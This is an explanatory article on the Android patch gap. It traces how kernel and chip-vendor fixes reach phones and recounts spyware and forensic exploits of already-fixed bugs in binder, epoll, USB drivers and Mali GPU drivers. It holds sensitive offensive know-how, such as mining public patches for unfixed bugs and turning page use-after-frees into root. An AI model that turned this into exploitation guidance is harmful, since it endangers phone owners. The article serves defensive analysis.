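# The Android patch gap: how attackers use kernel bugs that are already fixed upstream, and what AI changes

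## How a kernel fix reaches an Android phone

The Android patch gap is the time between a software fix becoming public upstream and reaching people's phones. Upstream means whoever writes the original code. For the kernel, the core of a phone's software, that is usually the Linux project or a chip vendor such as Qualcomm. Downstream means whoever builds that code into a product, first Google and then phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi. Google can't send most fixes straight to every Android phone. The exception, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025), is a set of modules that Google updates through its Play system. The kernel is not one of them, so a kernel fix has to pass through several organisations, and each can delay it.

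### The kernel and the app sandbox

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It hands out memory, decides which program runs when, and controls the hardware. Each driver is kernel code that operates one piece of hardware, such as the graphics processor (GPU) or the Wi-Fi chip. To draw a picture, an app makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the driver operates the GPU, because the app cannot control it directly.

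Android runs every ordinary app in a sandbox. Each app has its own user ID, so one app cannot open another's files. A set of access rules called SELinux further limits what the app may touch, and a filter called seccomp blocks many system calls. The kernel enforces all of these restrictions, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory can give an app the rights of root, the administrator account, and turn SELinux off. The app can then read any other app's data. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), a study of Android exploits built by AI agents, counted an exploit only if an ordinary app became root, stopped SELinux from blocking anything and read a protected file.

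Five terms recur in the cases.

- A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its maker has published a fix. Example: when Google fixed CVE-2025-48595 in June 2026, it warned that attackers might already be using the bug against selected targets. (A CVE number is a bug's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)
- An n-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known or fixed but still open on devices that lack the fix. Example: a Linux bug with a fix from January, on a phone that last took an update in December.
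- Local privilege escalation means going from limited code execution on a device to full control of it. Example: a torch app that abuses a driver bug to become root.
- An exploit chain is several exploits used in sequence. Example: a web page that takes over the browser, escapes the browser's sandbox and then attacks the kernel.
- A use-after-free is a memory bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Example: a driver releases a buffer but keeps its address, an attacker refills the space, and the driver acts on the attacker's data.

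Privilege escalation is usually the last step in an exploit chain, and Android has many bugs that allow it. *Android Security Patch Levels*, a running tally of Google's security bulletins, counted 40 privilege escalation bugs in June 2026 but only one that let an attacker run code remotely.

### From Linux to the phone

A fix for Linux itself starts in the mainline, the development version of the kernel, which takes in more than 200 changes on an average day. Phones instead run long-term-support (LTS) kernels, older versions that Linux maintainers keep supplying with fixes for some years. A maintainer therefore has to backport the fix, or adapt it to the older code. The fix may not reach the LTS kernels if nobody recognises that it closes a security hole, or if the older code differs so much that the change no longer applies.

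Google then merges the fix into its Android Common Kernels (ACK), each of which is an LTS kernel plus patches that Android needs. According to Google's documentation for the Android Open Source Project, it normally merges each LTS release as soon as it comes out. For example, Linux 6.1.75 went into the Android 14 kernel based on Linux 6.1.

Until 2021, phone makers and chip vendors built their own whole kernels and had to merge the Linux fixes themselves. That year, with Android 12 and Linux 5.10, Google began building a single core kernel for all of them, the Generic Kernel Image (GKI), and hardware drivers moved into separate modules. These modules connect to the core through a fixed list of functions and data called the Kernel Module Interface.

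That interface created a new way for a fix to be lost. Google freezes it before each Android release so that existing drivers keep working with later kernels, and a fix that adds a field to a shared data structure would break them. Google makes an exception for a serious security problem that it cannot solve another way. Otherwise it may alter the patch, or drop it if Android devices do not need it. If Google misjudged a patch, the bug would stay open on every phone that uses the branch.

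Google cuts dated release branches from the common kernel, and phone makers choose one as the base of their firmware. The Android Open Source Project schedules these releases quarterly. Check-in for the December 2026 builds closed on December 1, and the builds were due on December 15. A fix that arrived on December 2 has to wait for the next quarter unless a phone maker requests a respin, which is a rebuild of an existing release with extra patches. The phone maker must file the request itself, and the project's instructions tell it to check that the patch is already in the development branch before applying it to the dated one. A respin adds only the requested patches, not the other changes Google has merged since the release, so a kernel built last week can be based on code from many months ago.

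Google also reduces support for each dated branch over time. Android Open Source Project's *android16-6.12 release builds* gives the dates for the August 2025 branch. For roughly six months, phone makers could request ordinary fixes. From March 1, 2026, they could get only security patches listed in Google's Android Security Bulletin, and only by asking explicitly. Google closed the branch on September 1, 2026. A maker still using it in May 2026 could not get a new build with a Linux fix that was missing from the bulletin, so it had to move to a newer branch and test the phone again.

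In the last stage, the phone maker combines the kernel with its drivers, tests the result and ships it, in some regions only after mobile carriers approve. The owner then has to install it. Google's documentation "strongly encouraged" makers to keep up with LTS releases, but Google only required phones that launch with Linux 5.4 or later to take an LTS update twice a year, according to *Android Device Longevity*, a talk from its kernel team (Kjos, 2024). The December 2025 bulletin (Android Open Source Project, 2025) required phones that launched with Android 12 and Linux 5.4 to run at least version 5.4.292. A maker can follow the twice-yearly rule and still delay a fix by about six months.

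Merging whole LTS releases does work, though, because a merge carries every fix in the release, whether or not anyone has flagged it as a security fix. Google began doing this for its Pixel phones in 2018, and according to Kjos's figures, the merges had already fixed 92% of the security bugs that the bulletins cited in 2019.

Each kernel also receives fixes for only a limited time. Linux developers have shortened support for LTS kernels, and Google now supports its newer common kernels for four years, but makers promise seven or more years of updates for many phones sold since 2024. Support for Android 15's Linux 6.6 kernel ends in July 2028, so phones using it must move to a newer kernel series before then, which requires reworking their drivers. Google already considers phones on the 5.4 kernels vulnerable because support for those kernels ended on January 1, 2026.

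### From a chip vendor to the phone

Google's merges cover only the core kernel. Chip vendors supply the drivers for the GPU, the modem and many other parts, along with firmware, the software that runs on the chip's own processors. The vendors write the fixes for this code and send them to phone makers. Each phone maker works out which of its models need a fix, fits the driver patch into its own version of Android, packages it with the firmware and ships an update. Fixes for Mali GPUs go through an extra stage because Arm designs the GPUs and other companies build them into their chips.

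*Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) measured delays along this route for Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Unisoc, which together supply 99% of smartphone chipsets. The study linked 3,676 vulnerabilities to 437 chipsets and 6,866 phone models. It did not track Arm, so the delays it found do not apply directly to Mali drivers.

The first wait is for the vendor's patch. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they publish a bug. Qualcomm met that limit for 19.9% of the bugs that outsiders reported, and Samsung for 46.9%. Qualcomm took 348 days to patch 95% of them. Severe bugs were not patched noticeably faster than mild ones. This wait comes before the patch gap itself, because no fix is public yet.

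The phone maker then has to ship the fix in an update. Half of the affected phone models had an update within 71 days of the vendor's public announcement, while the slowest 5% took more than 266 days. (A later passage of the same paper puts the median at 52 days.) For a typical bug, the last phone model to get the fix received it 182 days after the first. These figures cover only bugs that did receive an update, on phones whose makers' changelogs the researchers could collect, so the true picture is probably worse. About 40% of the bugs whose fixes should have reached at least one phone appeared in no changelog. Phone makers may have fixed some of those without listing them, but owners have no way to check.

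Fixes are delayed partly because each bug can affect hundreds of phone models. Chip vendors reuse code from one generation to the next, and on average 93% of a new chipset's known vulnerabilities came from earlier chipsets. The median MediaTek bug affected 652 phone models, and the median Qualcomm bug affected 277. Every phone maker has to repeat the patching work for each of its own models.

### What the patch level promises

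Only the Android Security Bulletin, which Google has published since August 2015, gives these two routes a common deadline. Phone makers and chip vendors receive a private version about 30 days before each bulletin is published so that they can test the patches. A phone's settings show its security patch level, a date that refers to one bulletin.

Each full bulletin has two such dates. For April, a maker that declares 2026-04-01 must have included every fix in the first part of the bulletin, plus everything from earlier bulletins (Android Open Source Project, 2026). A maker that declares 2026-04-05 must also have included the second part, which contains the kernel and chip-vendor fixes. A phone that shows the first date may therefore have none of that month's kernel fixes.

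A listing in the bulletin works as a deadline for a fix, but it doesn't reliably show when phones got it. The March 2026 bulletin (Android Open Source Project, 2026) includes a critical Linux file system bug with a CVE number from 2024. Phones that followed the LTS releases may have had the fix long before the bulletin came out.

The larger weakness is that the Android bulletins omit many chipset bugs. Google lets a phone maker declare the latest patch level without fixing bugs that appear only in a chip vendor's or phone maker's own bulletin. Klischies and colleagues found that the Android bulletins included 35% of chipset vulnerabilities in 2019, 59% in 2021 and 25% in 2023. The share fell because researchers were finding many more bugs in MediaTek and Unisoc chips, and those two vendors reported fewer than a quarter of theirs to Google, while Samsung reported none. So in 2023 a maker could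 follow Google's rules and still sell a phone that showed the latest patch level but lacked fixes for most of that year's known chipset bugs. Bugs listed in the Android bulletins were also less likely to stay unfixed permanently. That is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if makers use the bulletins to decide what to fix.

Linux bugs can also be missing from the bulletins. Of the 17 kernel bugs that Shehada and Qian's agents turned into working Android exploits, only three had appeared in a bulletin during the study period. Fixes for the other 14 could still reach phones through LTS merges, but no patch level required phone makers to ship them by a given date.

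Listed fixes can also be faulty. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Google withdrew seven CVEs from the December bulletin, six because a fix was incomplete and one because the fix could interfere with contactless payments. One of the seven returned in March as a critical bug.

Full bulletins have also become less frequent. Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) announced that they would appear only in March, June, September and December, with the other months reserved for urgent bugs, such as those that attackers are already exploiting. The July 2025 bulletin was empty, August had six bugs and September had 119. A fix that Google does not class as urgent can therefore wait three months for a deadline. The pattern was less clear in 2026. The July bulletin listed no bugs. GoogleWatchBlog's *Android* (2026) interpreted this to mean that no urgent bug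 needed fixing, while *Android Security Patch Levels* interpreted it to mean that the details had been left out. November was supposed to be a light month, but its bulletin had 215 bugs, more than September's 180.

Fewer deadlines give phone makers more time to test, as Google intended, but they also keep finished patches private for longer. Android Authority estimated that tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies have access to the patches during that time. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android that applies such patches early, included 77 of November's 215 fixes in its October 21 release. Its developers have warned that details could leak to attackers while the patches are still private, but the risk is so far hypothetical.

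Fixes announced in a bulletin don't reach a phone whose maker has stopped building updates. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), 43.6% of active Android devices run Android 13 or older and receive no new fixes.

### What an attacker can read in a public fix

A Linux fix is a public list of the lines a developer removed and added, with a message explaining why. An added length check shows that the old code accepted any length, and an added lock shows that two operations could collide. Many fixes also have a tag naming the earlier change that introduced the bug, which an attacker can use to work out which Android branches are affected. Shehada and Qian used the same public material to work out when each branch was vulnerable. With a patch, an attacker doesn't have to search millions of lines of code for an unknown bug, but they still have to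 confirm that a given phone has the faulty code, find a way to trigger it from inside an app, and build an exploit that gets past the kernel's defences.

Google keeps finished patches out of Android's open code base until it releases the public bulletin. Android Authority explained that adding them earlier would publicise the vulnerabilities while phone makers were still testing. This secrecy gives phone makers a head start on bugs that Google fixes in its own code, but it does very little for bugs fixed first in Linux, where the change is public before it reaches an Android branch or the bulletin.

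Closed-source drivers slow attackers down but don't remove the risk. As soon as one phone model receives the update, anyone can compare its new files with the old ones and look for what changed. Klischies and colleagues pointed out that this puts models still waiting for the same fix at risk. They found a median gap of about six months between the first and last models to receive a fix.

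## Binder, epoll and USB: bugs fixed in Linux but still open in Android

In at least three cases, attackers had exploits for Android kernel bugs that Linux developers had already fixed. One bug was in binder, the driver that apps and system services use to exchange messages, and Google suspected that the Israeli spyware company NSO Group had an exploit for it. Customers of Cytrox, another spyware company, used a bug in epoll, the system call that lets a program wait for activity on many files or connections at once. In Serbia, the authorities unlocked a student's phone with a tool that exploited bugs in several Linux USB drivers. The tool came from Cellebrite, which sells such equipment to police forces.

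| Bug | Part of the kernel | Linux fix | Known or suspected use | Android bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-2215 | Binder | February 2018 | Suspected by late summer 2019 | October 2019 |
| CVE-2021-1048 | Epoll | September 2020 | October 2021 | November 2021 |
| CVE-2024-53104 | USB webcam driver | November 2024 | Mid-2024 and December 25, 2024 | February 2025 |
| CVE-2024-53197 | USB sound driver | November 2024 | Same exploit chain | About April 2025 |
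| CVE-2024-50302 | USB touchpad driver | By February 2025 | Same exploit chain | After February 2025 |

### The binder bug

Syzbot, an automated system that tests the kernel with odd sequences of requests, reported the binder bug on public mailing lists in November 2017. Binder could free a block of memory while epoll still held its address, which is a use-after-free. In February 2018, developers fixed the bug in Linux 4.14 and in Google's Android common kernels based on Linux 3.18, 4.4 and 4.9. But Google never listed the fix in an Android Security Bulletin, and many phones already on sale didn't get it. Stone (2019), writing for Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, found the bug still present on Google's own Pixel 2 with the September 2019 patch level, 19 months after the fix reached the common kernels.

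Merging LTS releases, the usual way to get missed Linux fixes, would not by itself have helped these older phones, because Linux maintainers had applied the fix only to the 4.14 series. Phone makers on an older series had to merge Google's common kernel to get it, and no patch level required them to.

Stone and a colleague, Jann Horn, wrote an exploit confirming that the bug let an ordinary app read and write all of kernel memory. Chrome's renderer, the tightly restricted process that handles web pages, could also reach the bug, so an attacker who also had a browser exploit could take over a phone through a malicious website. Binder is largely the same on every phone, so one exploit could work on many models with little or no adjustment. Stone estimated that most Android devices made before September 2018 were vulnerable. They included the Huawei P20 and Samsung's Galaxy S7, S8 and S9, according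 to inks' *Analyzing Android's CVE-2019-2215 (/dev/binder UAF)* (2019).

Google learned of the exploit in late summer 2019, when it received details, but no exploit code, for an Android "capability" that NSO was apparently marketing as part of a chain for installing its Pegasus spyware. According to those details, the bug was a use-after-free that an attacker could exploit from inside Chrome's sandbox on the Pixel 1 and 2 but not the Pixel 3, and it had been fixed in Linux 4.14 and later without a CVE. Stone compared the Pixel 2 and Pixel 3 kernels and found one change to binder that matched every detail, unlike the roughly 25 other changes.

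Stone reported the bug to the Android team on September 26, 2019, and Project Zero gave the team seven days instead of the usual 90 before going public. Google added the bug to the October bulletin on October 6 and had updates for its Pixel phones a day later, about 20 months after the Linux fix became public.

Project Zero never obtained a sample of the exploit, and Stone named no victims. Many separate details of the marketed exploit match the binder bug, which makes the identification convincing. The claim that somebody used the exploit against real people is weaker because it depends on marketing material and what was already known about NSO's business. Whoever described the exploit knew that Linux had fixed the bug, which suggests that the seller expected the exploit to keep working because Android lacked the fix.

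### The epoll bug

The epoll bug began as a mistake in another security fix. On August 26, 2020, Linux's LTS kernels received a patch for a memory bug in epoll. The patch let the kernel start using the record of an open file while it was destroying that record, which led to a use-after-free. Syzbot found the mistake, and a correction reached the LTS kernels between September 9 and 12. Anyone who kept up with Linux releases was exposed for about two weeks.

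On Android the exposure lasted much longer, partly because of Google's bulletin. The December 2020 bulletin listed the faulty August patch, which obliged every phone maker to include it, but did not list the correction, which was already three months old. Horn concluded in *CVE-2021-1048* that makers that copied only the fixes named in bulletins added the bug to their phones and did not have to remove it until November 2021. Makers that merged whole LTS releases also got the correction. The Pixel 4 XL, for example, may have been vulnerable from December 2020 to February 2021 and received the correction in a routine LTS merge in March.

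Google could have caught the error by searching the tags on Linux fixes for later corrections to the patches in its bulletins. Horn ran that search on the Linux patches in the 2020 and 2021 bulletins and found six other patches with follow-up corrections. None of those corrections had clear security implications, so this kind of mistake may be rare.

Google caught the exploit in October 2021, on an up-to-date Samsung phone running the latest version of Chrome. The target had received an email with a one-time link that looked like one from a URL shortener. The linked page used a zero-day in Chrome to take over the renderer, then used the epoll bug to escape the sandbox and inject code into privileged processes. Lecigne and Resell (2022), in *Protecting Android users from 0-Day attacks*, concluded that this campaign and two others that year delivered Predator, spyware that could record audio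 and hide apps. They were highly confident that Cytrox had packaged the exploits and sold them to government-backed customers, probably in Egypt, Armenia, Greece, Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire, Serbia, Spain and Indonesia. Each campaign had tens of targets. Google did not identify the targets, though it had seen attackers use the same kind of link against journalists.

At the time, the Linux fix was more than a year old, but every Samsung kernel still had the bug. Pixel phones had received the fix through their LTS merges. Owners of fully updated Samsung phones could do nothing about the bug. The fix entered the Android bulletin on November 6, 2021, 14 months after Linux had it.

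Horn thought there was a good chance that the attackers had searched for memory fixes that Linux had and Android lacked. Lecigne and Resell wrote that Cytrox's developers had taken advantage of the delay before such fixes reached phones. Neither account includes direct evidence of how the developers found this bug. The dates support the idea, because the bug existed in current Linux releases for only two weeks, and after that the fix and Syzbot's report were public. Cytrox could still have found it independently by studying the kernel of a Samsung phone.

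Epoll is an attractive target because Chrome's sandbox lets the renderer use it but blocks most other kernel features. In July 2026, a notice on the security site Openwall (2026) described Bad Epoll, a newer flaw in the same code that could also give an attacker control of an Android phone from inside the renderer. Such bugs are uncommon. Of roughly 130 vulnerabilities that researchers had exploited in kernelCTF, Google's contest for Linux kernel exploits, only about ten were candidates for rooting Android. An attacker searching Linux patches for a way into phones will therefore discard most of them.

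Another surveillance company, Wintego, used CVE-2021-0920, a Linux bug that developers had discussed publicly on the kernel mailing lists in September 2016. They had written a patch, but nobody submitted it. According to Project Zero's *A deep dive into an in-the-wild Android exploit* (2022), Wintego had been using the bug since at least November 2020 and combined it with browser exploits to take over Samsung phones remotely. Linux developers fixed the bug in July 2021, after researchers had detected the attacks.

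Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* notes that the binder, epoll and Wintego bugs were the only core-kernel bugs that attackers had then been caught using on Android, and that Linux developers had known about all three beforehand. GPU driver bugs were a separate, larger group, accounting for five of the seven exploited Android bugs that year. Three cases is a small sample, and it includes only detected attacks. Stone also asked whether researchers mostly find familiar kinds of bugs because they know how to detect them.

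### The USB bugs and a student's phone in Serbia

On December 25, 2024, seven men in plain clothes forced a 23-year-old student activist into a car in Belgrade and drove him to a police station. He had been taking part in that winter's student protests. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025) uses the pseudonym Vedran for him. He switched off his Samsung Galaxy A32 and handed it over, and officers questioned him for about six hours.

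Amnesty's technicians later found from the phone's logs that someone had switched it on in the meantime and, at 20:24, connected a device to its USB port. Four minutes later the attackers were running code as root, and by 20:37 they had unlocked the screen. They then tried to install an app. Amnesty could not identify it, but the attempt resembled earlier cases in which Serbian authorities had installed the NoviSpy spyware on phones they had unlocked with Cellebrite's tools. A request for a PIN or fingerprint appears to have blocked the installation.

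The attackers' equipment imitated a series of USB accessories, including a webcam, two sound cards, a touchpad and a mouse. When someone plugs in an accessory, the kernel reads its description and chooses a driver. Linux includes special code for many old products that do not follow the USB standard, and the equipment imitated models that triggered this code. The webcam code, for instance, dated from 2010 and applied to a single model.

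Amnesty had shared its evidence with Google, and Benoît Sevens of Google's Threat Analysis Group identified three bugs that the chain probably used. The webcam driver bug (CVE-2024-53104) allowed writes past the end of a buffer. The sound driver bug (CVE-2024-53197) let an accessory change its description after the kernel had set aside memory for it, which could also corrupt memory. The touchpad bug (CVE-2024-50302) leaked leftover data from kernel memory, which can help an attacker prepare the other steps. Amnesty could not tell whether every fake accessory had contributed to the successful attack.

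#### What physical access changes

The binder and epoll exploits needed code running on the phone, either in an app or in a hijacked browser, and the sandbox limited which parts of the kernel that code could reach. A USB accessory communicates with kernel drivers directly, so the attackers needed neither an app nor a browser exploit, and Vedran did not have to click on anything. The attack also worked on a locked phone whose owner had not entered a passcode since it was switched on, so switching his phone off before handing it over did not protect Vedran.

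An attacker who holds the phone can also try repeatedly. The equipment connected the fake mouse at least 42 times, and further rounds of exploitation went on for more than an hour after the screen was unlocked, according to the logs. Police can also keep a phone they cannot yet open until a tool supports it. A seized phone that stays switched off receives no updates, so a fix usually protects it only if it was installed before the arrest.

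A USB exploit is harder to use at scale than spyware sent by link, which can reach people in other countries. The exploit works on one phone at a time, and someone has to take that phone from its owner. Amnesty estimated that the bugs could affect more than a billion Android devices, but considered the risk of other attackers reusing the exploit relatively low because it required physical access and a lot of engineering. Cellebrite's customers did not have to do that engineering because they were buying a finished product.

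Phone makers can also block this kind of attack without fixing each driver. Amnesty recommended that phones refuse new or untrusted USB accessories while locked, which would stop a fake webcam from reaching its driver even if the driver lacked the latest patch.

#### Which fixes came before the attack

The Linux fixes for the webcam and sound-card bugs were both public before the attack on December 25. Sevens posted the one-line webcam patch, *media* (Sevens, 2024), on November 7. A reviewer asked for it to go into Linux 6.12, which was close to release, but the maintainer submitted it for 6.13 instead. It still reached older kernels quickly. Linux 4.19.324, which MITRE's *CVE-2024-53104* (2024) lists as fixed, is dated November 17 in the Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 4.19.324* (2024). The bug received its CVE number on December 2, and the attack came 48 days after Sevens posted the patch. Google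 listed the fix in the February 2025 bulletin.

The sound-card patch, *UPSTREAM* (Sevens), dates from November 20, five weeks before the attack. The bug received its CVE number on December 27, two days after the attack, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-53197* (2024). Android had not listed the fix when Amnesty published its findings in February 2025. Tenable's *CVE-2024-53197* links the bug to news of an Android update and to a US government alert of April 9, which puts the Android fix around then.

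The order is less certain for the touchpad bug. Amnesty reported that Linux had fixed it by February 2025 but gave no date for the fix, so the fix may not have been public on December 25.

Cellebrite did not need any of these patches to find the bugs. Amnesty had first seen traces of the same exploit in mid-2024, in a case outside Serbia, and that evidence led Google to the bugs, which were then fixed in Linux. The exploit was therefore a zero-day at first, and it remained useful after Linux published the fixes. A phone with the Linux fix would have been safer in both this case and the epoll case, but only the epoll case suggests that publishing a patch can create a risk, because that fix may have helped attackers find the bug.

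It is also unclear how well the February bulletin protected phones. Amnesty wrote that the webcam fix protected patched phones from the entire chain, but in an appendix it described the webcam and the sound card as parts of separate attempts, each of which could give an attacker control of the kernel. If the appendix is right, a phone with only the February fix might still have been vulnerable to the sound-card attack.

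After investigating an earlier Amnesty report from December 2024, Cellebrite announced on February 25, 2025 that it had stopped the "relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products. Amnesty could not establish whether the company had considered Vedran's case. The Serbian Security-Information Agency, whose officers had detained him, did not respond to Amnesty's questions.

A different Cellebrite exploit, found in the earlier Serbian investigation, used a bug that had no patch yet. Amnesty International's *Serbia* reported that the authorities had used the exploit in December 2023 to get privileged access to an environmental activist's phone. It relied on CVE-2024-43047, a bug in Qualcomm's driver for a digital signal processor, a chip that handles tasks such as audio. Project Zero identified the bug from Amnesty's evidence, and Qualcomm released a patch in October 2024. Faster updates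 from Google or the phone maker could not have closed the hole during those ten months.

### Why the fixes went unrecognised

Linux developers have traditionally treated security bugs much like other bugs, describing what a change did to the code and leaving others to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw. Neither the binder fix nor the epoll fix received a CVE number at the time, which Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) calls "Linux's standard". Google still counted both bugs as zero-days because nobody had identified them as security problems in Android before the attacks were discovered.

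The descriptions did contain clues. The binder patch mentioned a use-after-free, a type of bug that attackers look for. But Android's security team later said that neither Syzbot's report nor the Linux 4.14 patch pointed out any security implications. The epoll correction was titled as a fix for a "regression", which could just as easily have meant a slow or broken feature.

This makes the work harder for defenders than for attackers, because a phone maker that picks out security fixes by hand has to recognise every dangerous one, while an attacker needs only one that the phone maker missed. In a discussion of the Cytrox attacks on the Linux news site LWN (2022), some readers argued that companies distributing Linux should pay much more attention to Syzbot's public reports and run the test programs that come with many of them. That could have flagged both bugs early, but somebody would still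 have to decide which of Syzbot's many reported crashes an attacker could exploit.

Since 2024 the Linux project has assigned CVE numbers itself, and it gives them to almost any fix that might affect security, which amounts to thousands a year. A security fix is now much less likely to lack a number, but readers can tell little from the number about how urgent the fix is. The webcam bug's CVE entry, for example, was public for 23 days before the attack on Vedran's phone, and its description repeated the patch's wording about out-of-bounds writes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the bug to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on February 5, 2025, six weeks after the attack.

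Even organisations that follow Linux closely handled the webcam fix unevenly. Three releases of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux for computers, received it automatically through ordinary stable updates. Ubuntu's developers had to add it to a fourth by hand, and did so only in February 2025, according to an *APPLIED* message on the kernel-team mailing list.

Google already knew that the bugs in the Serbian case were dangerous, so better labels would not have been enough. Sevens wrote the webcam patch after Amnesty's evidence led Google to the flaw, although the patch's description did not mention that attackers were using it. Another Google engineer copied the sound-card fix into an Android kernel. The webcam fix still took about three months to get from the Linux mailing list to an Android bulletin, and the sound-card fix took longer. In 2019, when a finished patch for the binder bug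 was also available, Google added that bug to its bulletin ten days after Stone reported it.

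## The Mali GPU bugs that Arm fixed and phones did not

In 2022, Android phones went for months without fixes for several bugs in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. Arm had publicly described the bugs as vulnerabilities and released corrected drivers, whereas Linux developers had never marked the binder and epoll fixes as security fixes. Google's own researchers had found five of the Mali bugs, and an outsider had sent Google a working exploit for another, CVE-2022-38181, which attackers were exploiting by November.

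### Why attackers choose GPU drivers

Ordinary apps can reach the GPU driver directly. Google (2024) explained that Android allows this for speed, because the screen would stutter if an app had to pass every drawing request through a separate process. Android instead loads the GPU maker's software into the app's own process and lets it call the kernel driver from there. Any other code in the app runs in the same process and can make the same calls. A malicious torch app can therefore directly call a large and complicated piece of kernel code, usually written in C, which does little to prevent memory mistakes.

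The driver is also useful to an attacker because it manages the memory that the app and the GPU share. It hands out this memory in whole pages, the fixed-size blocks into which the kernel divides memory, and later takes them back. If it takes a page back but leaves the app's access in place, the app can read and change whatever the kernel stores there next. If the kernel stores a page table there, which records the memory a program or the GPU may use, the attacker can edit it to reach the rest of the phone's memory.

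Many kernel defences don't stop this. Some hide where the kernel's code and data are, and others prevent an attacker from diverting the kernel into running the wrong code. In 2026, Lukas Maar of the security company Calif exploited the same kind of page bug in phone makers' own drivers. Calif pointed out that such an attack works without locating the kernel's code and data or diverting the kernel.

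One GPU exploit can also work on phones from many brands, because most Android phones have either a Mali GPU or a Qualcomm Adreno GPU, with Mali the more common. But a Mali exploit doesn't work on an Adreno phone, even one from the same maker, whereas a bug in the core Linux kernel can work on phones with any chip. Calif described this as a trade-off, because core kernel bugs that have survived years of checking often give an attacker weaker control over memory and need more adjustment for each model.

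Detected attacks fit this reasoning. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We're All in this Together*, counted nine Android zero-days that attackers were caught using in 2023. Five were local privilege escalation bugs, four of them in GPU drivers. Elsewhere they counted five GPU driver zero-days, two in Mali and three in Adreno. The two figures agree if the fifth GPU bug was one of the year's two information leaks. These bug counts don't show how many phones attackers broke into.

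The 2022 total was only three zero-days. Stone and colleagues thought attackers might have needed fewer that year because n-days stayed usable for so long. CVE-2022-38181 is the clearest example of such an n-day.

### The report that Android marked "Won't Fix"

Man Yue Mo, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, found CVE-2022-38181 in the Mali driver of Google's Pixel 6. The bug was a use-after-free in the code for a pool of memory that apps can borrow for GPU work and then return.

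When an app returned a block of this memory in the normal way, the driver erased the app's reference to it and put the block on a list of memory that the kernel could reclaim if the phone ran short. An app could also put a block on that list with a request meant for other kinds of memory, but then the driver kept the reference, even after the kernel had reclaimed the block. If the app then asked to return the block, the driver would act on whatever had taken its place. GitHub's *Pwning the all Google phone with a non-Google bug* describes how Mo used this to rewrite kernel code from an ordinary app, become root and turn SELinux off.

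Mo reported the bug to the Android security team on July 12, 2022, and sent the full exploit two days later, according to GitHub Security Lab's timeline. The team replied that it could not turn SELinux off with the exploit. Mo suspected a mismatch in firmware versions and sent a revised file. On July 20 the team rated the bug high severity.

On August 4 the team changed the label to "Won't Fix". It now considered the bug "a device-specific issue instead of a security vulnerability on the Android Platform". It had passed the report to Arm, which owned the code, and suggested that Mo contact the phone's customer support. Mo asked whether the bug was really out of scope even though it affected the Pixel 6. Five days later the team confirmed that it was, without explaining why.

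The label makes some sense, since Arm wrote the driver and its fix could serve every phone maker that used it. But the bug gave any app full control of a phone that Google sold, and Google would still have to put Arm's fix into that phone.

Mo had also written to Arm directly on August 5. Arm agreed on August 15 that the bug was a vulnerability, asked Mo in September to wait 30 more days before publishing, and released a corrected driver, version r40p0, on October 7. That was 87 days after Mo's first report.

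### The attacks and the two Android dates

Google's Threat Analysis Group found attackers using the bug in November 2022. The attackers texted shortened links to people in Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan (Lecigne, 2023, *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms*). The links led to a page that attacked the phone and then forwarded the visitor to a genuine website, such as the parcel-tracking page of the Italian delivery company BRT.

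On Android, the attackers used one exploit to take over Chrome's renderer, a second to escape the browser's sandbox, and the Mali bug to take control of the phone. Lecigne did not name the company behind the exploits. Google never obtained the spyware or other program that the Android chain was meant to install.

Lecigne could not tell whether the attackers had an exploit before Mo's report reached Arm. They may have found the bug themselves, making it a zero-day when they began, or they may have learned of it from Arm's corrected driver. Either way, Pixel 6 owners had no update in November that fixed the Mali bug. (Lecigne dates Arm's fix to August, but Mo's timeline and Google's review of the year's zero-days both put it in October.)

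Lecigne also wrote that these attacks would not have affected a fully updated phone. For the Android chain in November, that can only have been true because Chrome's developers had fixed the chain's first bug in October. The attackers were targeting Chrome versions older than 106, so an up-to-date browser would have stopped the attack at its first step. But the Mali bug in the kernel remained unpatched, and attackers with a newer browser exploit, or with a malicious app already on the phone, could still have used it.

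The Android fix is dated to both January and April 2023, and both dates are correct. Google fixed its own Pixel phones in January, with the 2023-01-05 patch level, 90 days after Arm's release. The Android Security Bulletin listed the bug in April, six months after Arm's release and nine months after Mo's report. Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo could have taken the fix from Arm at any time after October 7, 2022, but no patch level required it until April.

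The January fix was also silent, as Google's bulletin that month did not include the CVE number or either of Google's two internal numbers for the bug. Another phone maker checking Google's announcements for Mali fixes would not have known that Pixel phones had just received one.

Google's review described n-days like this one as working like zero-days, because the owner's only defence was to stop using the phone. Google had counted the binder and epoll bugs as zero-days, but it was less sure about counting these. This time, Mo had told Android about the bug, and Arm had told phone makers to apply the fix.

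Google also criticized phone makers, including itself. SecurityWeek quoted a version of Lecigne's post that named Pixel, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo among the vendors that had not taken Arm's patch. That version also said attackers had been able to "freely exploit the bug for several months". The post now names no phone makers and says only that vendors did not take the patches immediately.

### Five more bugs and "Mind the Gap"

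While Mo was waiting for Arm's fix, phones were already missing fixes for five other exploitable Mali bugs. Jann Horn of Project Zero had seen a preview of Maddie Stone's talk about CVE-2021-39793, an earlier Mali bug that attackers had used against the Pixel 6. That bug was in the driver's memory management, so Horn started checking the same driver and found the five bugs in three weeks.

Three of the five bugs let an app keep using memory pages after the driver had freed them. Another corrupted kernel memory, and the last revealed physical memory addresses, which can help with other steps of an attack. Project Zero reported the bugs to Arm in June and July 2022. Arm released fixes for them (CVE-2022-33917 and CVE-2022-36449) on July 25 and August 18 and published the corrected source code.

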